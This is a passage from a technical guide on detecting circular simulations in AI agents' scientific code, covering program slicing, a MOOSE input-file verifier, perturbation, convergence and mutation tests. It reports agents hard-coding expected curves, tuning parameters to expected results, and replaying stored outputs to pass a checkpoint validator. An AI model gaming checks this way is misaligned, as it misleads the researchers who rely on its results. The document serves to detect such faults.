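An unknown number of the 114 submissions that failed on integrity contain circular simulations, and some of the 21 that passed may contain them too. The number of circular simulations could therefore be higher or lower than the number of failures. If agents got better at describing their code accurately but not at testing their claims, the number of failures could fall while the number of circular simulations stayed the same.

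## Reading the code for what it encodes

A reviewer can often detect a circular simulation without running it, by tracing the main result back through the code to the values it came from. If none of those values describes the process that should have produced the result, the simulation can't have tested that process.

### Tracing a number to its sources

The procedure has four steps:

1. Write down the claim under test and list the quantities in the generating process that decide whether it is true.
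2. Find the line that produces the headline number, the one that the report's conclusion depends on.
3. Trace every quantity in that line back to where its value first enters the program.
4. Mark each of these sources as measured, computed by a separate calculation, chosen, or copied from the expected answer.

If the headline number doesn't depend on the quantities in step 1, the simulation is circular for that claim. It's best to finish step 1 before opening the code, because a reviewer who reads the code first may assume that whatever it calculates is what the study meant to test.

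Consider again the engineer who wants to know whether a 50-nanosecond pulse performs a controlled-Z gate with a fidelity of at least 0.9. The answer depends on the coupling strength g, the pulse length t and the noise on the chip. Suppose the agent gives her this program:

```python
 1  import numpy as np
 2  g = 2 * np.pi * 10e6               # coupling measured on the chip
 3  t = 50e-9                          # pulse length from the settings
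 4  V = 0.96                           # state quality
 5  start = np.array([1, 1, 1, 1]) / 2
 6  target = np.array([1, 1, 1, -1]) / 2
 7  phase = g * t
 8  pulse = np.diag([1, 1, 1, np.exp(1j * phase)])
 9  evolved = pulse @ start
10  total = np.vdot(evolved, evolved).real
11  noise = np.eye(4) / 4
12  rho = V * np.outer(target, target) + (1 - V) * noise
13  F = (target @ rho @ target).real
14  print("phase:", phase, "total probability:", total)
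15  print("fidelity:", F)
```

The simulation prints a phase of 3.14, a total probability of 1 and a fidelity of 0.97. It looks complete on a quick reading because it takes the pulse settings, evolves the state and adds noise.

The main result is F, on line 15. Line 13 calculates F from `target` and `rho`, and line 12 builds `rho` from `V`, `target` and `noise`. The programmer typed in all three, so there is nothing further to trace.

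| Source | Line | What the program uses it for | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| `V` | 4 | Setting the quality of the state | Chosen |
| `target` | 6 | The output state, in line 12 | Copied from the expected answer |
| `target` | 6 | The standard of comparison, in line 13 | Chosen |
| `noise` | 11 | The random part of the state | Chosen |

Line 13 correctly uses the target as the reference for computing the fidelity, but line 12 wrongly uses it in place of the state that the pulse produced. A reviewer should therefore mark each use of a value, not just each variable.

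Neither g nor t is in the table. They affect only the phase and the total probability printed on line 14. The program evolves the state in lines 7 to 9 but doesn't use the result to calculate F. If the engineer deleted lines 7 to 10 and the printout on line 14, the fidelity would still be 0.97.

One change repairs the program:

```python
12  rho = V * np.outer(evolved, evolved.conj()) + (1 - V) * noise
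```

The trace from F now reaches g and t, and the fidelity falls to 0.90 for a 40-nanosecond pulse and 0.61 for a 25-nanosecond one. The value of V is still a guess, so the program can test the pulse length but not the noise on the chip. The reviewer should look for a calibration record before marking g as measured, because the only evidence so far that it was measured is a comment the agent wrote.

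This procedure would have exposed the agent that wrote a simulation of quantum particles but plotted decay curves with typed-in constants, because a trace back from the figures ends at the constants, not the simulation. Tuned parameters are harder to catch. The multiplier of 0.27 in the galaxy-clustering program would look like a chosen value, and a reviewer could learn that it came from the expected curves only by checking the project's history or asking the agent.

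### Automating the trace

Software engineers call the automated form of this procedure program slicing. In *Program Slicing*, Weiser (1984) defined a slice as a reduced program that produces the same values for chosen variables at a chosen line. In an earlier study, he found that experienced programmers slice programs in their heads when debugging.

Weiser's method needs a list of the variables each line uses and a list of those it changes. The tool starts from the headline number and works backwards. When a line changes a tracked variable, the tool keeps that line and starts tracking the variables it uses. The tool then adds any `if` or `while` statement that decides whether a kept line runs, tracks the variables in that condition, and repeats until there is nothing left to add. For F in the original gate program, it would keep lines 4, 6, 11, 12 and 13, plus the import.

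*A Survey of Program Slicing Techniques* (Tip, 1994) describes a version that uses a graph. Each statement is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another if the second depends on the first. The slice is every point from which arrows lead to the result. A tool can then check whether the path the reviewer is asking about exists. A reviewer can also start from the other end with a forward slice, which *Program Slicing in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) defines as the statements that a chosen computation affects. In the gate program, a forward slice from g and t would include the phase but not F.

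Some paths carry very little information. If line 4 were `V = 0.96 if g > 0 else 0`, the fidelity would depend on g, but only through a yes-or-no condition that any working chip meets. *Sliced Slices* (2014) separates the data slice, which contains the statements that supply values, from the control slice, which contains the conditions that decide which statements run. The data slice for F would still contain only typed-in values.

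A path can also exist without affecting the result. If the agent added `F = F / total` after line 13, a slice for F would include the whole evolution of the state, because `total` comes from `evolved`. But the total probability is 1 for every pulse, so dividing by it would not change the fidelity.

No tool can remove all such false paths. Weiser proved this with a program that runs an arbitrary calculation and then sets x to 1. The line that sets x belongs in the smallest possible slice only if the calculation eventually stops, and no algorithm can decide that for every program, so practical tools keep any line that might affect the result. If a tool can follow values through every file and function call and finds no path from the input to the result, that is strong evidence of circularity. Finding a path is only weak evidence that the simulation is sound, and the reviewer may have to change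 the input to see whether the result changes.

That asymmetry depends on the tool never omitting a relevant line. *SLICEMATE* (2025) uses language-model agents to compute slices. They may handle messy code better, but they can overlook a dependency, so a missing path would be much weaker evidence.

The size of the code is another difficulty. In *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases*, Milroy, Baker and colleagues (2018) looked for the causes of unexpected differences in the output of a climate model with about 1.5 million lines of code. Finding one cause by hand had taken several months. They discarded code that the run never used and output that the problem barely affected, which left 660,000 lines, and then used the assignments to build a graph linking the variables. They found that most changes to the model quickly spread through the simulated atmosphere and affected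 most variables. In such a model, almost every parameter has a path to almost every output, so finding a path is only weak evidence that the code assumes its result.

The code a reviewer reads may also differ from the code that ran. Computational notebooks, which mix code with results, let users run pieces of code in any order and then edit or delete them. *Managing Messes in Computational Notebooks* (Head, Hohman and colleagues, 2019) cites a finding that nearly half of public notebooks on the code-sharing site GitHub include pieces that ran out of order. The paper presents a tool that records all the code that runs. When a user clicks on a result, the tool highlights the slice, meaning the lines that produced that result, which it takes from the record rather than the visible page. For work by an AI agent, the slice should also come from a log of what ran, because the agent may have changed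 its scripts after producing the headline number.

A slice is more informative than the structural check that Yu and colleagues use, which looks for required components but does not show whether they affect the result.

### Rebuilding the equations from an input file

Slicing can show that a line affects the result, but not whether the line contains the right physics. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that checks the physics directly for one platform, MOOSE, an open-source program engineers use to simulate problems such as heat flow and the deformation of solids.

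MOOSE users don't program the equations themselves. They write an input file that lists ready-made objects, each of which contributes a known term or condition. This abbreviated file describes fluid seeping through a porous block:

```
[Kernels]     DarcyFluxPressure    variable = pressure
[BCs]         DirichletBC          boundary = left     value = 1.0e6
              DirichletBC          boundary = right    value = 0.0
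[Materials]   conductivity         value = 1e-9
```

A kernel is an object that adds a term to an equation. Here the kernel and the material together give −∇·(k∇p) = 0, where p is the pressure and k, the conductivity, is 10⁻⁹. The next two objects fix the pressure at a million pascals on the left and zero on the right. The file sets no condition on the other sides, so MOOSE treats them as sealed. Leaving out an object changes the physics without causing an error.

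The verifier reads such a file and rebuilds the problem it encodes. It looks up each kernel in a table of 130 types and records the term, its coefficient, the variables it links and the region where it applies. It also records the boundary conditions, the starting conditions, whether the problem changes over time, and the size and duration of the simulation. It then puts the list into a standard form, for example by recombining a diffusion term that a programmer has split in two.

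Next, the verifier compares each item in the list with a reference. Numbers must agree to within one part in a million. A missing or extra term counts as a violation. If the verifier can't recover a value or doesn't recognise an object, it marks the check as unresolved. It never runs the simulation or relies on a language model's judgment.

Song and colleagues tested the verifier on altered versions of correct input files. In 962 cases they changed the wording but not the physics, for instance by renaming a variable, and the verdict never changed. A simpler comparison of objects and settings wrongly flagged 742 of these files. They also made 1,313 changes to the physics, such as deleting a term or doubling a coefficient. The verifier accepted none of these changes. It flagged 1,286, left nine unresolved, and could not rebuild an equation for the other 18.

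### What the verifier found

The benchmark, MooseBench, has 220 requests in ordinary engineering language. One is for the concentration of a substance across a thin membrane, with a value of 1 on one side and 0 on the other. Others combine several processes. Each request has an expert reference file that the models never had access to.

Three models wrote an input file for each request in a single attempt. Between 41 and 60 per cent of the files that ran violated the reference. The table also includes two newer models, which first wrote down the specification to implement.

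| Model | Files that ran, out of 220 | Violated the reference | Only unresolved checks | Met every check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 145 | 59 (41 per cent) | 27 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 112 | 66 (59 per cent) | 13 | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91 | 55 (60 per cent) | 6 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol, with specification | 143 | 97 (68 per cent) | 9 | 37 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, with specification | 133 | 40 (30 per cent) | 18 | 75 |

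"Ran" is defined loosely and includes files that started solving before an error or showed no error within two seconds. The result is similar for files that ran to completion, 39 to 56 per cent of which violated the reference. Wrong coefficients and boundary conditions were the most common faults.

Most outputs with a violation were also inaccurate. Song and colleagues solved a subset of 98 problems and compared the answers with the reference solutions. Of 63 comparable outputs with a violation, 56 were off by more than 1 per cent, and the median error was about twice the size of the correct answer. Only six of the 48 outputs that passed every check were off by more than 1 per cent. In the two worst of those six, the grid was too coarse to resolve a thin reaction layer, a problem the verifier doesn't check for.

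The figures may overstate how often a current agent would make these mistakes. The models had one attempt and no feedback, and Song and colleagues ran the OpenAI models with reasoning turned off. An agent that could think longer, run the file and examine the output might correct some of its errors. It could still miss others, because a file that solves the wrong equation can converge to a smooth, plausible answer.

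These rates also measure how often the physics is wrong, not how often a simulation is circular, although the two faults can overlap. One of the study's demonstrations removes the source term from a diffusion problem, and the simulation still runs to the end. Citing that run as evidence that the source has little effect would be circular, and the verifier would flag the missing term.

The verifier would also catch some other ways an assumed answer gets into the code. It checks the starting conditions of any problem that changes over time, so it would flag a run that began in the expected final state when the request specified a different start. It would miss a plotting script that ignored the MOOSE output and drew a hard-coded curve, because it reads only the input file.

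### Free-form code and wrong specifications

The method works because a MOOSE kernel has a fixed meaning. A Python line such as `speed += (21.0 - speed) * dt` isn't labeled with the equation it belongs to, and a programmer could write the same equation in many other ways, so a tool would have to work out what the whole program does. Song and colleagues think their approach could extend to FEniCS, FreeFEM and FiPy, which also expose equations term by term. OpenFOAM, a popular program for fluid flow, would need a different approach. Anyone setting an agent a task can make the work easier to check by asking for one of the more transparent languages.

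Even in MOOSE, the verifier is reliable only if the specification is correct. Song and colleagues had to correct 38 reaction terms that had the wrong sign in 34 of their own reference files. Before the correction, the verifier would have flagged a file with the right sign as a violation.

The danger is greater when a model writes the specification. In one experiment, seven models read each request and wrote a specification, then an input file. A verifier compared the two and gave the model a list of differences to fix. Three of the models produced worse final files this way than when they checked their own work. GPT-5.4 mini's files got worse in 35 cases. In 28 of them, the specification contained an error, the verifier reported that the input file disagreed with it, and the model changed the file to match.

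Song and colleagues then corrected the specifications in stages. They scored each file from 0 to 1 by how much of the expert reference it satisfied. With the original specifications, the three models scored 0.018 to 0.048 lower with the verifier's list than with self-checking. Once every correctable error was fixed, they scored 0.012 to 0.047 higher with the list. This is good evidence that the specifications caused the problem, since the models and their initial files stayed the same.

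### Claim, artefact and verdict

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) proposes a framework for checking AI-produced research in any field. It distinguishes the claim (what the author states), the artefact (what the computer runs) and the verdict (what the tool reports). For the gate, the claim is that the pulse works, the artefact is the 15-line program, and the verdict is a fidelity of 0.97.

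The artefact may not represent the claim, and the verdict may not be correct for the artefact. A reliable tool prevents only the second problem. Python multiplies the matrices correctly, so 0.97 is the right answer for the program as written, but it is not an answer about the pulse.

The clearest evidence for the first gap comes from mathematics, where a program called Lean can check a formal proof with near certainty. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a version of GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write that argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors and returned a valid proof. Lean therefore confirmed the theorem without checking the user's argument.

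They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. One estimate in the written paper requires control of four extra derivatives, whereas the Lean version requires five. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it does not confirm that step of the paper.

Bastounis and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. Eigner and colleagues conclude that a person must make some of the decisions. A reviewer may still be able to resolve a particular ambiguity, and can trace the gate program in a few minutes.

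The framework starts by freezing the claim. Before any tool runs, someone records the claim in the author's words, so that nobody can replace it with an easier one later. If the wording is ambiguous, they list every reading. Each tool then works from the frozen claim rather than from another tool's code, which might contain a misreading.

Next, the auditor writes a literal sentence describing what the code does. Eigner and colleagues give the example "the code checks the identity for a=2, b=3 only". For the gate program, this would be: "The code mixes the target state with 4 per cent random noise and calculates how closely the mixture matches the target." Comparing this sentence with the claim makes it obvious that the pulse is missing. The auditor does not see the reasoning of whoever wrote the code, because an explanation of what a line is meant to do can make it harder to notice what it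 does.

The audit also includes perturbation tests and mechanical checks of details such as a simulation's boundary conditions and units. It ends with one of five verdicts. The last column shows how they apply to the gate.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The audit found no difference from the claim | The code uses the measured coupling, pulse length and noise |
| Proof-changed | The claim holds, but by a different argument | The code uses a different method from the one in the paper |
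| Statement-changed | The artefact establishes something else | The code tests a typed-in mixture |
| Undecided | The audit can't establish whether they match | The paper doesn't say whether 0.9 applies to one starting state or all of them |
| Not proven | A faithful attempt failed | The right simulation never finishes |

If several verdicts apply, "statement-changed" takes priority, because readers would mistake the result for an answer to the original question. Eigner and colleagues wrote these categories with proofs in mind and did not include a separate verdict for circularity. A circular program would usually fall under "statement-changed".

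### Agreement between AI systems

Eigner and colleagues argue that when several AI systems agree that the code matches the claim, their agreement is no evidence that it does, because systems that misread the claim in the same way will also agree.

This is right if the systems share all their mistakes, but too strong otherwise. Suppose two systems each misread a claim 20 per cent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they always agree, and their shared reading is still wrong 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are right 64 per cent of the time and both are wrong 4 per cent. Even if two wrong readings always coincide, the chance of error when they agree falls to 4/68, or about 6 per cent.

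Models that learned from similar text probably fall somewhere in between. Eigner and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which programs that people had written independently failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. In their implementation, a single AI writes the code for every tool and translates it back, so its mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

They have tried only part of the framework, on one small mathematical example with two claims. The first was that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n, which three tools confirmed. The second was that the largest value of xe^(−x), for x of zero or more, is 0.37. The software split this claim in two, because 0.37 could be exact or rounded. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.368. Two of the tools refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one, and the third was inconclusive.

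The example shows why an ambiguous claim needs splitting. But Eigner and colleagues did not run the audit, which is the step that would detect a circular simulation, so nobody knows how many mismatches it would find or how long it would take.

### When the request assumes the result

Comparing code with a request can't reveal an assumption that both contain. Suppose the engineer had asked the agent to "calculate the fidelity of the target state with a quality of 0.96". Line 12 of the original program does that, so every item would match, and an auditor who had fixed the request as the claim to check would have to call the program faithful. Using the result as evidence that the pulse works would still be circular.

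One of the MooseBench requests could cause this problem. It describes a tube in which substance A becomes B and B becomes C. A collector at the right-hand end removes C, which the request represents by fixing the concentration of C there at zero. A correct input file has to include that condition, and the verifier would pass the file. The simulation can show how C spreads along the tube, but it can't test whether the collector keeps up with the supply, because fixing the concentration at zero already assumes that it does.

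Requests to AI agents sometimes contain such assumptions, as the plasma-wave task showed. A reviewer should therefore take the claim from the finished report's conclusion and treat the request as another place the expected answer might appear.

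## Changing the inputs to see whether the check can fail

If a reviewer can't tell from the code whether the pulse affects the fidelity, they can change the pulse and rerun the program. If the change makes the claim false and the check still passes, the check doesn't test the claim.

The reviewer should write down the expected result before the run, because almost any response can seem reasonable afterwards. The formula derived earlier, F = (5 − 3 cos φ)/8, gives the gate's fidelity for any phase φ. If the engineer changes the pass mark to 0.95, a sound program should pass pulses of about 42 to 58 nanoseconds, pass those longer by any multiple of 100 nanoseconds, and fail the rest.

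The examples below compare the time-evolution program with the circular 15-line program from the previous section, which ignores the pulse and always gives a fidelity of 0.97.

### Removing the effect

As a negative control, the engineer sets the pulse length to zero. The time-evolution program gives a fidelity of 0.25 and fails its check, as it should. The circular program gives 0.97 and passes, so its check can't detect a missing pulse.

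One control run is enough here because neither program involves chance. But an AI agent analysing data may give a different answer each time, so a reviewer needs many runs with the effect and many without it. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), using GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). For the control, they shuffled each column separately, which keeps the values but destroys any relationship between columns.

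The researchers ran the agent 100 times on each real dataset and 100 times on its shuffled version. They trusted a yes only if the average score on the real data was reliably above 50 and the two sets of scores overlapped by less than 20 per cent. Five datasets met both conditions. On a sixth, the agent leaned towards yes with an average of 55.8, but the overlap was 28 per cent. Someone who ran the agent once on that dataset could easily have received a yes that was hard to distinguish from its response to shuffled data. The researchers chose the 20 per cent limit themselves, and this dataset would have passed with a limit of 30 per cent.

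A control can also mislead if it removes the wrong thing. *When AI Does Science* (2025) tested three radiation biology findings by an AI system called Kosmos, partly by comparing the genes Kosmos chose with random sets. One finding held up, one remained unproven and one was false. But choosing genes at random treats them as interchangeable, and genes in the same biological pathway tend to vary together, so an ordinary pathway might stand out from random sets for reasons unrelated to the claim.

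A crash doesn't count as a failed check either. In the version of the gate program that sets `t = np.pi / g`, setting the coupling g to zero causes a division by zero. Reducing g to a thousandth of its value avoids the crash, but the program still reports a fidelity of 1 because it makes the pulse a thousand times longer.

### Changing one input

In a perturbation test, the engineer changes the pulse instead of removing it. Halving the pulse's length should reduce the fidelity to 0.625. It does in the time-evolution program, but in the circular program the fidelity stays at 0.97.

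The change to the input has to be large enough to visibly affect the output. Fidelity peaks at a pulse length of 50 nanoseconds, so shortening the pulse by 1 per cent only reduces fidelity to 0.9998. A reviewer who rounded to three decimal places would see no change and might wrongly call the program circular.

The change also has to be to the generating process. Lowering V, the circular program's typed-in quality parameter, from 0.96 to 0.90 reduces the fidelity to 0.925. An agent could then truthfully report that changing an input made the check fail, even though the pulse still had no effect.

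When an agent analyses data, the input to change is the evidence in the files. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) used 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells. They edited copies of each dataset to reorder the data harmlessly, remove the evidence for the right answer, or support a different answer. They confirmed each edit with a statistic chosen in advance.

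Three Claude models answered 95 per cent of the questions correctly with the original data and 83 per cent with no data. When the evidence was reversed to point to a different answer, they followed it in only 61 per cent of runs. Accuracy was 41 per cent when a correct answer counted only if the model also responded to both the removal and the reversal. In one run, the agent noticed that the gene it needed, PECAM1, was missing from the data, but chose it anyway because it had ruled out the other options.

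An agent that answers from memory resembles an oracle function, except that the answer is stored in the model instead of the code. To test this explanation, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with codes in ten of the tasks. The models then followed the reversed evidence in 93 per cent of runs, up from 58 per cent. Evidently they could analyse the data, but stored information about the genes had interfered. Keeping the original answer isn't always a mistake, since a scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict well-established biology. But in most of the runs where the models kept it, they never mentioned a conflict.

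Zhang and Li also prove that a single run can't show whether an answer depends on the data, because two agents could take identical steps on the original files and still behave differently on altered ones. The altered files also must not reveal the change. During development, one agent detected a swap because a compressed file still contained an old file name.

### Drawing the inputs at random

An agent that knows the test inputs can store the expected outputs. The engineer can prevent this by waiting until the agent has handed over its code and then drawing pulse lengths at random between 0 and 100 nanoseconds. The time-evolution program should pass at about one in six of these lengths, so its chance of passing ten in a row is about 1 in 60 million. The circular program passes every time.

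Agents do try to replay stored outputs. In *LLM Agents as Resilience Engineers for Scientific Applications*, Nguyen, Bicer and colleagues (2026) asked agents to modify 16 scientific programs so the programs could save their progress and resume after a crash. A validator stopped each program partway through, restarted it, and compared the final output with that of an uninterrupted run. Some agents stored the expected output and replayed it, while others ignored the saved progress and repeated the calculation.

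The researchers responded by randomising the inputs, so that agents couldn't know the output in advance, and by clearing data between tests. They also stopped each program at a random point between 50 and 80 per cent of its normal running time, and required the resumed run to be clearly faster than starting from scratch.

However, random inputs rarely hit special cases. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) examined a benchmark that tests short programs for graphics processors on random inputs. Its checks caught 6,136 of 7,384 planted faults, or 83 per cent. They missed 79 per cent of the faults in numerical precision, because the tolerance was wide enough to accept them. They also missed 23 per cent of faults at the edges of arrays, because the official array sizes never triggered the code that handles leftover elements.

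Random inputs also fail to expose a program that calculates the assumed answer for each input. The agent that typed in exponential decay curves instead of simulating quantum particles could have produced a plausible value at any distance a reviewer chose.

### Refining the grid

In a convergence test, the programmer repeats a calculation with smaller steps or a finer grid and checks that the answer approaches a fixed value. Suppose the time-evolution program advances the state in small time steps instead of using the exact formula. The table shows its results for a 40-nanosecond pulse using Crank–Nicolson, a standard stepping method. The exact fidelity is 0.9284.

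| Time steps | Time-evolution program | Change | Circular program | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9103 | – | 0.97 | – |
| 8 | 0.9238 | 0.0136 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.9272 | 0.0034 | 0.97 | 0 |

Each time the number of steps doubles, the change in the sound program's result shrinks by a factor of four, as it should with this method. The circular program's result never changes, because the steps affect only a state that the result doesn't depend on, and a report could describe this as perfect convergence.

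Zero error at every resolution is a warning sign, since a calculation with only four time steps should be noticeably wrong. But a program that uses an exact formula has no stepping error, so the reviewer should find out where the zero comes from before judging the simulation.

A wrong program can also converge normally. Dovelos (2026), in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, studied the electrical resistance between an electrode on heart tissue and a distant ground. The true value is 93.95 ohms. He planted five one-line bugs in a correct program, such as swapping the conductivities of blood and tissue, and got values of 94.16, 136.7, 390.9, 590.0 and 0.393 ohms. All five versions converged as the grid became finer.

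So did one of three programs that language models had written for him. This program, written by the open-weight model Qwen 3.8, set the voltage at the electrode but never passed it to the equations for the surrounding tissue. Every point in the tissue stayed at zero volts, and the calculated resistance was about 1.5 million times too small. The output still changed smoothly with the grid, so a reviewer looking only for suspiciously constant results would have missed the error.

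Dovelos caught all six faulty programs with a separate checker that reads a written specification and the program's output, but not its code. The checker calculates a lower limit for the resistance from a voltage field that meets the boundary conditions, and an upper limit from a current that conserves charge. If the program's figure lies outside these limits, it is wrong. The faulty result of 94.16 ohms was only 0.2 per cent off, but the checker caught it because the voltages at one boundary didn't match the specification. The limits apply to the problem as specified, so the checker would miss an assumption in the specification itself.

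A better test of the solver is to give it a problem with a known answer. In the method of manufactured solutions, the programmer picks a solution, works out the extra source term that makes it satisfy the equation, and checks that the program returns the chosen solution. Salari and Knupp (2000) argue in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* that this can expose any coding mistake that affects how quickly the errors shrink as the grid is refined. A program that returned a stored answer would ignore the new source term and fail.

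Passing the test is still only verification, as *spectroxide* (2026) notes about a program for studying the cosmic microwave background. The test also covers only the solver, so it would miss a figure script that never uses the solver's output.

### Writing a second solver

A reviewer can also have someone write an independent program for the same problem and compare the results. For the gate, the second program might evolve the state in small steps while the first uses the exact formula. The comparison is most useful for pulses other than the intended 50-nanosecond one, because for that pulse even a program that copies the target agrees with a correct solver.

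*FrFNO* (2026), a study of neural networks that solve diffusion equations, checks its reference calculations with a second solver. The two solvers agreed to within 1.65 × 10⁻¹⁴. *FrFNO* concludes that this agreement, together with manufactured solutions, rules out convergence to a wrong answer. That conclusion is reasonable for the equation the solvers share, but, as in the decay-rate example, neither check can reveal a mistake in the equation itself.

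### Moving to another regime

A 100-nanosecond pulse turns the phase through a full circle and undoes the gate, so the fidelity should be 0.25, but the circular program still gives 0.97. A sound model may also fail under conditions it was never meant to cover. For example, very strong pulses can push real qubits into states other than |0⟩ and |1⟩, which the gate model leaves out. A failure there would limit where the model applies, but wouldn't make its result at 50 nanoseconds circular.

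Eulig (2026), in *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested agents' explanations by changing the regime. He gave the agents a simulation of a light sensor buried in ice, built with Geant4, an established program for tracking particles through matter. They had to find out whether photon arrival times could distinguish muons from electrons passing 10 to 25 metres away.

A muon travels in a straight line and emits light at a fixed angle, so light from one stretch of its path reaches the sensor in a sharp first burst. An electron sets off a shower of particles whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. The share of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first one is a good way to tell the two apart. At 10 metres, it averages 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. The overall spread of arrival times doesn't help at that distance because it is about the same for both particles.

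The study covers 28 episodes, each a complete attempt by one agent. Claude Opus 4.6 received each of four prompts five times, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro received each prompt once. Eulig coded an episode as "correct answer, wrong mechanism" if the result held up under the conditions the agent presented, but the explanation contradicted the agent's own data or claimed more than the agent had tested.

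| Prompt | What the agent received | Claude episodes with wrong mechanism | Gemini episodes with wrong mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The question, with no suggested method | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| B | The question and five steps, including a challenge to its own conclusions | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| C | The formula for the good measure and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| D | Background containing a false claim about electrons | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
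| Total | | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

In one more Gemini episode, the explanation was unsupported and the result didn't hold up either, so Eulig counted it as a detectable failure instead.

The three Claude agents that went wrong under prompt A all made the mistake of measuring the share of photons in roughly the first quarter of each event's own time range. At 10 metres this share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents concluded that electron light arrives in a sharper burst. The difference actually arose because electron events contained about eight times as many photons, so they were more likely to include a very late one. That late photon stretched the time range, which put most of the others in the first quarter. The difference had disappeared by 25 metres.

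Under prompt D, all five Claude agents noticed that their data contradicted the false claim. One then chose the spread of arrival times as its measure and said that a muon's path produces a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, but its own table gave 6.73 nanoseconds for muons at 10 metres and 6.52 for electrons.

Eulig proposes a regime-shift check to catch such errors. A reviewer uses the agent's explanation to predict which particle should have the larger value at a distance the agent didn't use to justify that explanation. The reviewer then gets the data for that distance, with a new run if necessary, and flags the claim if the prediction fails. This check flagged four of the seven wrong-mechanism episodes. A companion check, which recalculates the good measure from the agent's own data, flagged the three from prompt A. The companion check works only if someone already knows the good measure.

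Eulig designed both checks after coding the episodes, so seven out of seven isn't an estimate of how many new cases they would catch. He also coded every episode himself, and all the episodes use the same simulation. Neither check can confirm that an explanation is right.

A wrong mechanism is a different fault from circularity. The Geant4 simulation contradicted the agents' explanations, but the agents didn't act on this. A circular simulation never produces such a contradiction. If an agent had written its own simulator and built in the assumption that electron light arrives in a sharper burst, the agent's prediction would have held at every distance. The regime-shift check therefore needs a simulator or measurement that the reviewer already trusts.

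### Planting faults

Mutation testing measures how good a set of checks is by deliberately breaking the program. As *An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models* (2025) explains, the tester makes slightly changed copies of the program, called mutants, and runs all the checks on each one. A check "kills" a mutant if the mutant fails it, and mutants that pass every check survive. The original program has to pass all the checks, because otherwise a mutant's failure might not be due to the change.

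For the gate, the engineer replaces the calculated phase with five wrong values and keeps the pass mark at 0.95.

| Planted phase | Time-evolution program | Caught? | Circular program | Caught? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9π | 0.982 | No | 0.97 | No |
| 0.8π | 0.928 | Yes | 0.97 | No |
| 0.5π | 0.625 | Yes | 0.97 | No |
| 0 | 0.25 | Yes | 0.97 | No |
| −π | 1 | No | 0.97 | No |

The check on the time-evolution program catches three of the five alterations. A phase of 0.9π passes because the pass mark allows small errors, and raising the mark to 0.99 would catch that alteration too. Raising it to 0.99 doesn't help with the circular program, because the unaltered version then fails too.

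A phase of −π survives because a half turn backwards produces the same final state as a half turn forwards. Testers call this an equivalent mutant. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) recommends treating such mutants separately instead of counting them as missed faults. The fair score here is therefore three out of four.

The −π mutant still shows a weakness in the check. Fidelity depends only on the cosine of the phase, which is the same for a phase and its negative. With a 40-nanosecond pulse, a coupling of the wrong sign would give a phase of −0.8π instead of 0.8π. The two states have a fidelity of 0.74 with each other, but each has a fidelity of 0.928 with the target. The engineer would need another measurement to tell them apart.

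Scores also depend on who chooses the faults. *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (2026) tested a set of checks for software that supports AI agents. The checks had passed code that the developers believed correct and failed code they believed broken. Someone who hadn't designed the test cases then specified ten new faults, and the checks caught five. Three of the missed faults never took effect in any test case, and the other two corrupted internal data that no check could observe.

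Faults planted in scientific code to test a check should change the science it models. *Minimum Complete MR Subsets under Semantic-Mutation Fault Models* (2026) suggests breaking a conservation law, reversing a trend that should only go one way, slowing convergence, or distorting the shape of a result over time. Song and colleagues similarly altered physical terms to test their verifier for MOOSE files. In the circular gate program, the engineer should score faults in the pulse separately, because faults in V would be easy to catch and could produce a high overall score even if the check missed faults in the pulse.

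### Automating the checks

Few users have the training to choose and run all these tests. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) describes a system that automates some of them. One agent turns a request into a structured specification, and another writes and runs the solver. Between these two steps, a Judge Agent checks that the units are consistent, that the boundary and starting conditions are compatible, and that the method should converge. After the run, it looks for broken conservation laws, impossible values and other signs of error.

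Yang defines a silent failure as a wrong answer that the system returns without a warning. Without the Judge, this happened in 56 of 134 test cases (42 per cent). The checks before the run reduced the number to eight, and the checks afterwards reduced it to two (1.5 per cent). The Judge can also prevent a silent failure by rejecting the problem, so the system did not necessarily solve all the other cases. The 134 cases include 12 problems that Yang used to design the checks and 50 that he wrote to defeat them.

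The better evidence is a set of 72 blinded tasks from 12 outside scientists, who had already solved them with their own tools. The system succeeded on 64 (89 per cent), compared with 53 per cent without the Judge. A simulation that assumed its answer would have passed only if that answer was right. Yang founded the company that develops the system, but an independent coordinator collected the tasks before any of them were run.

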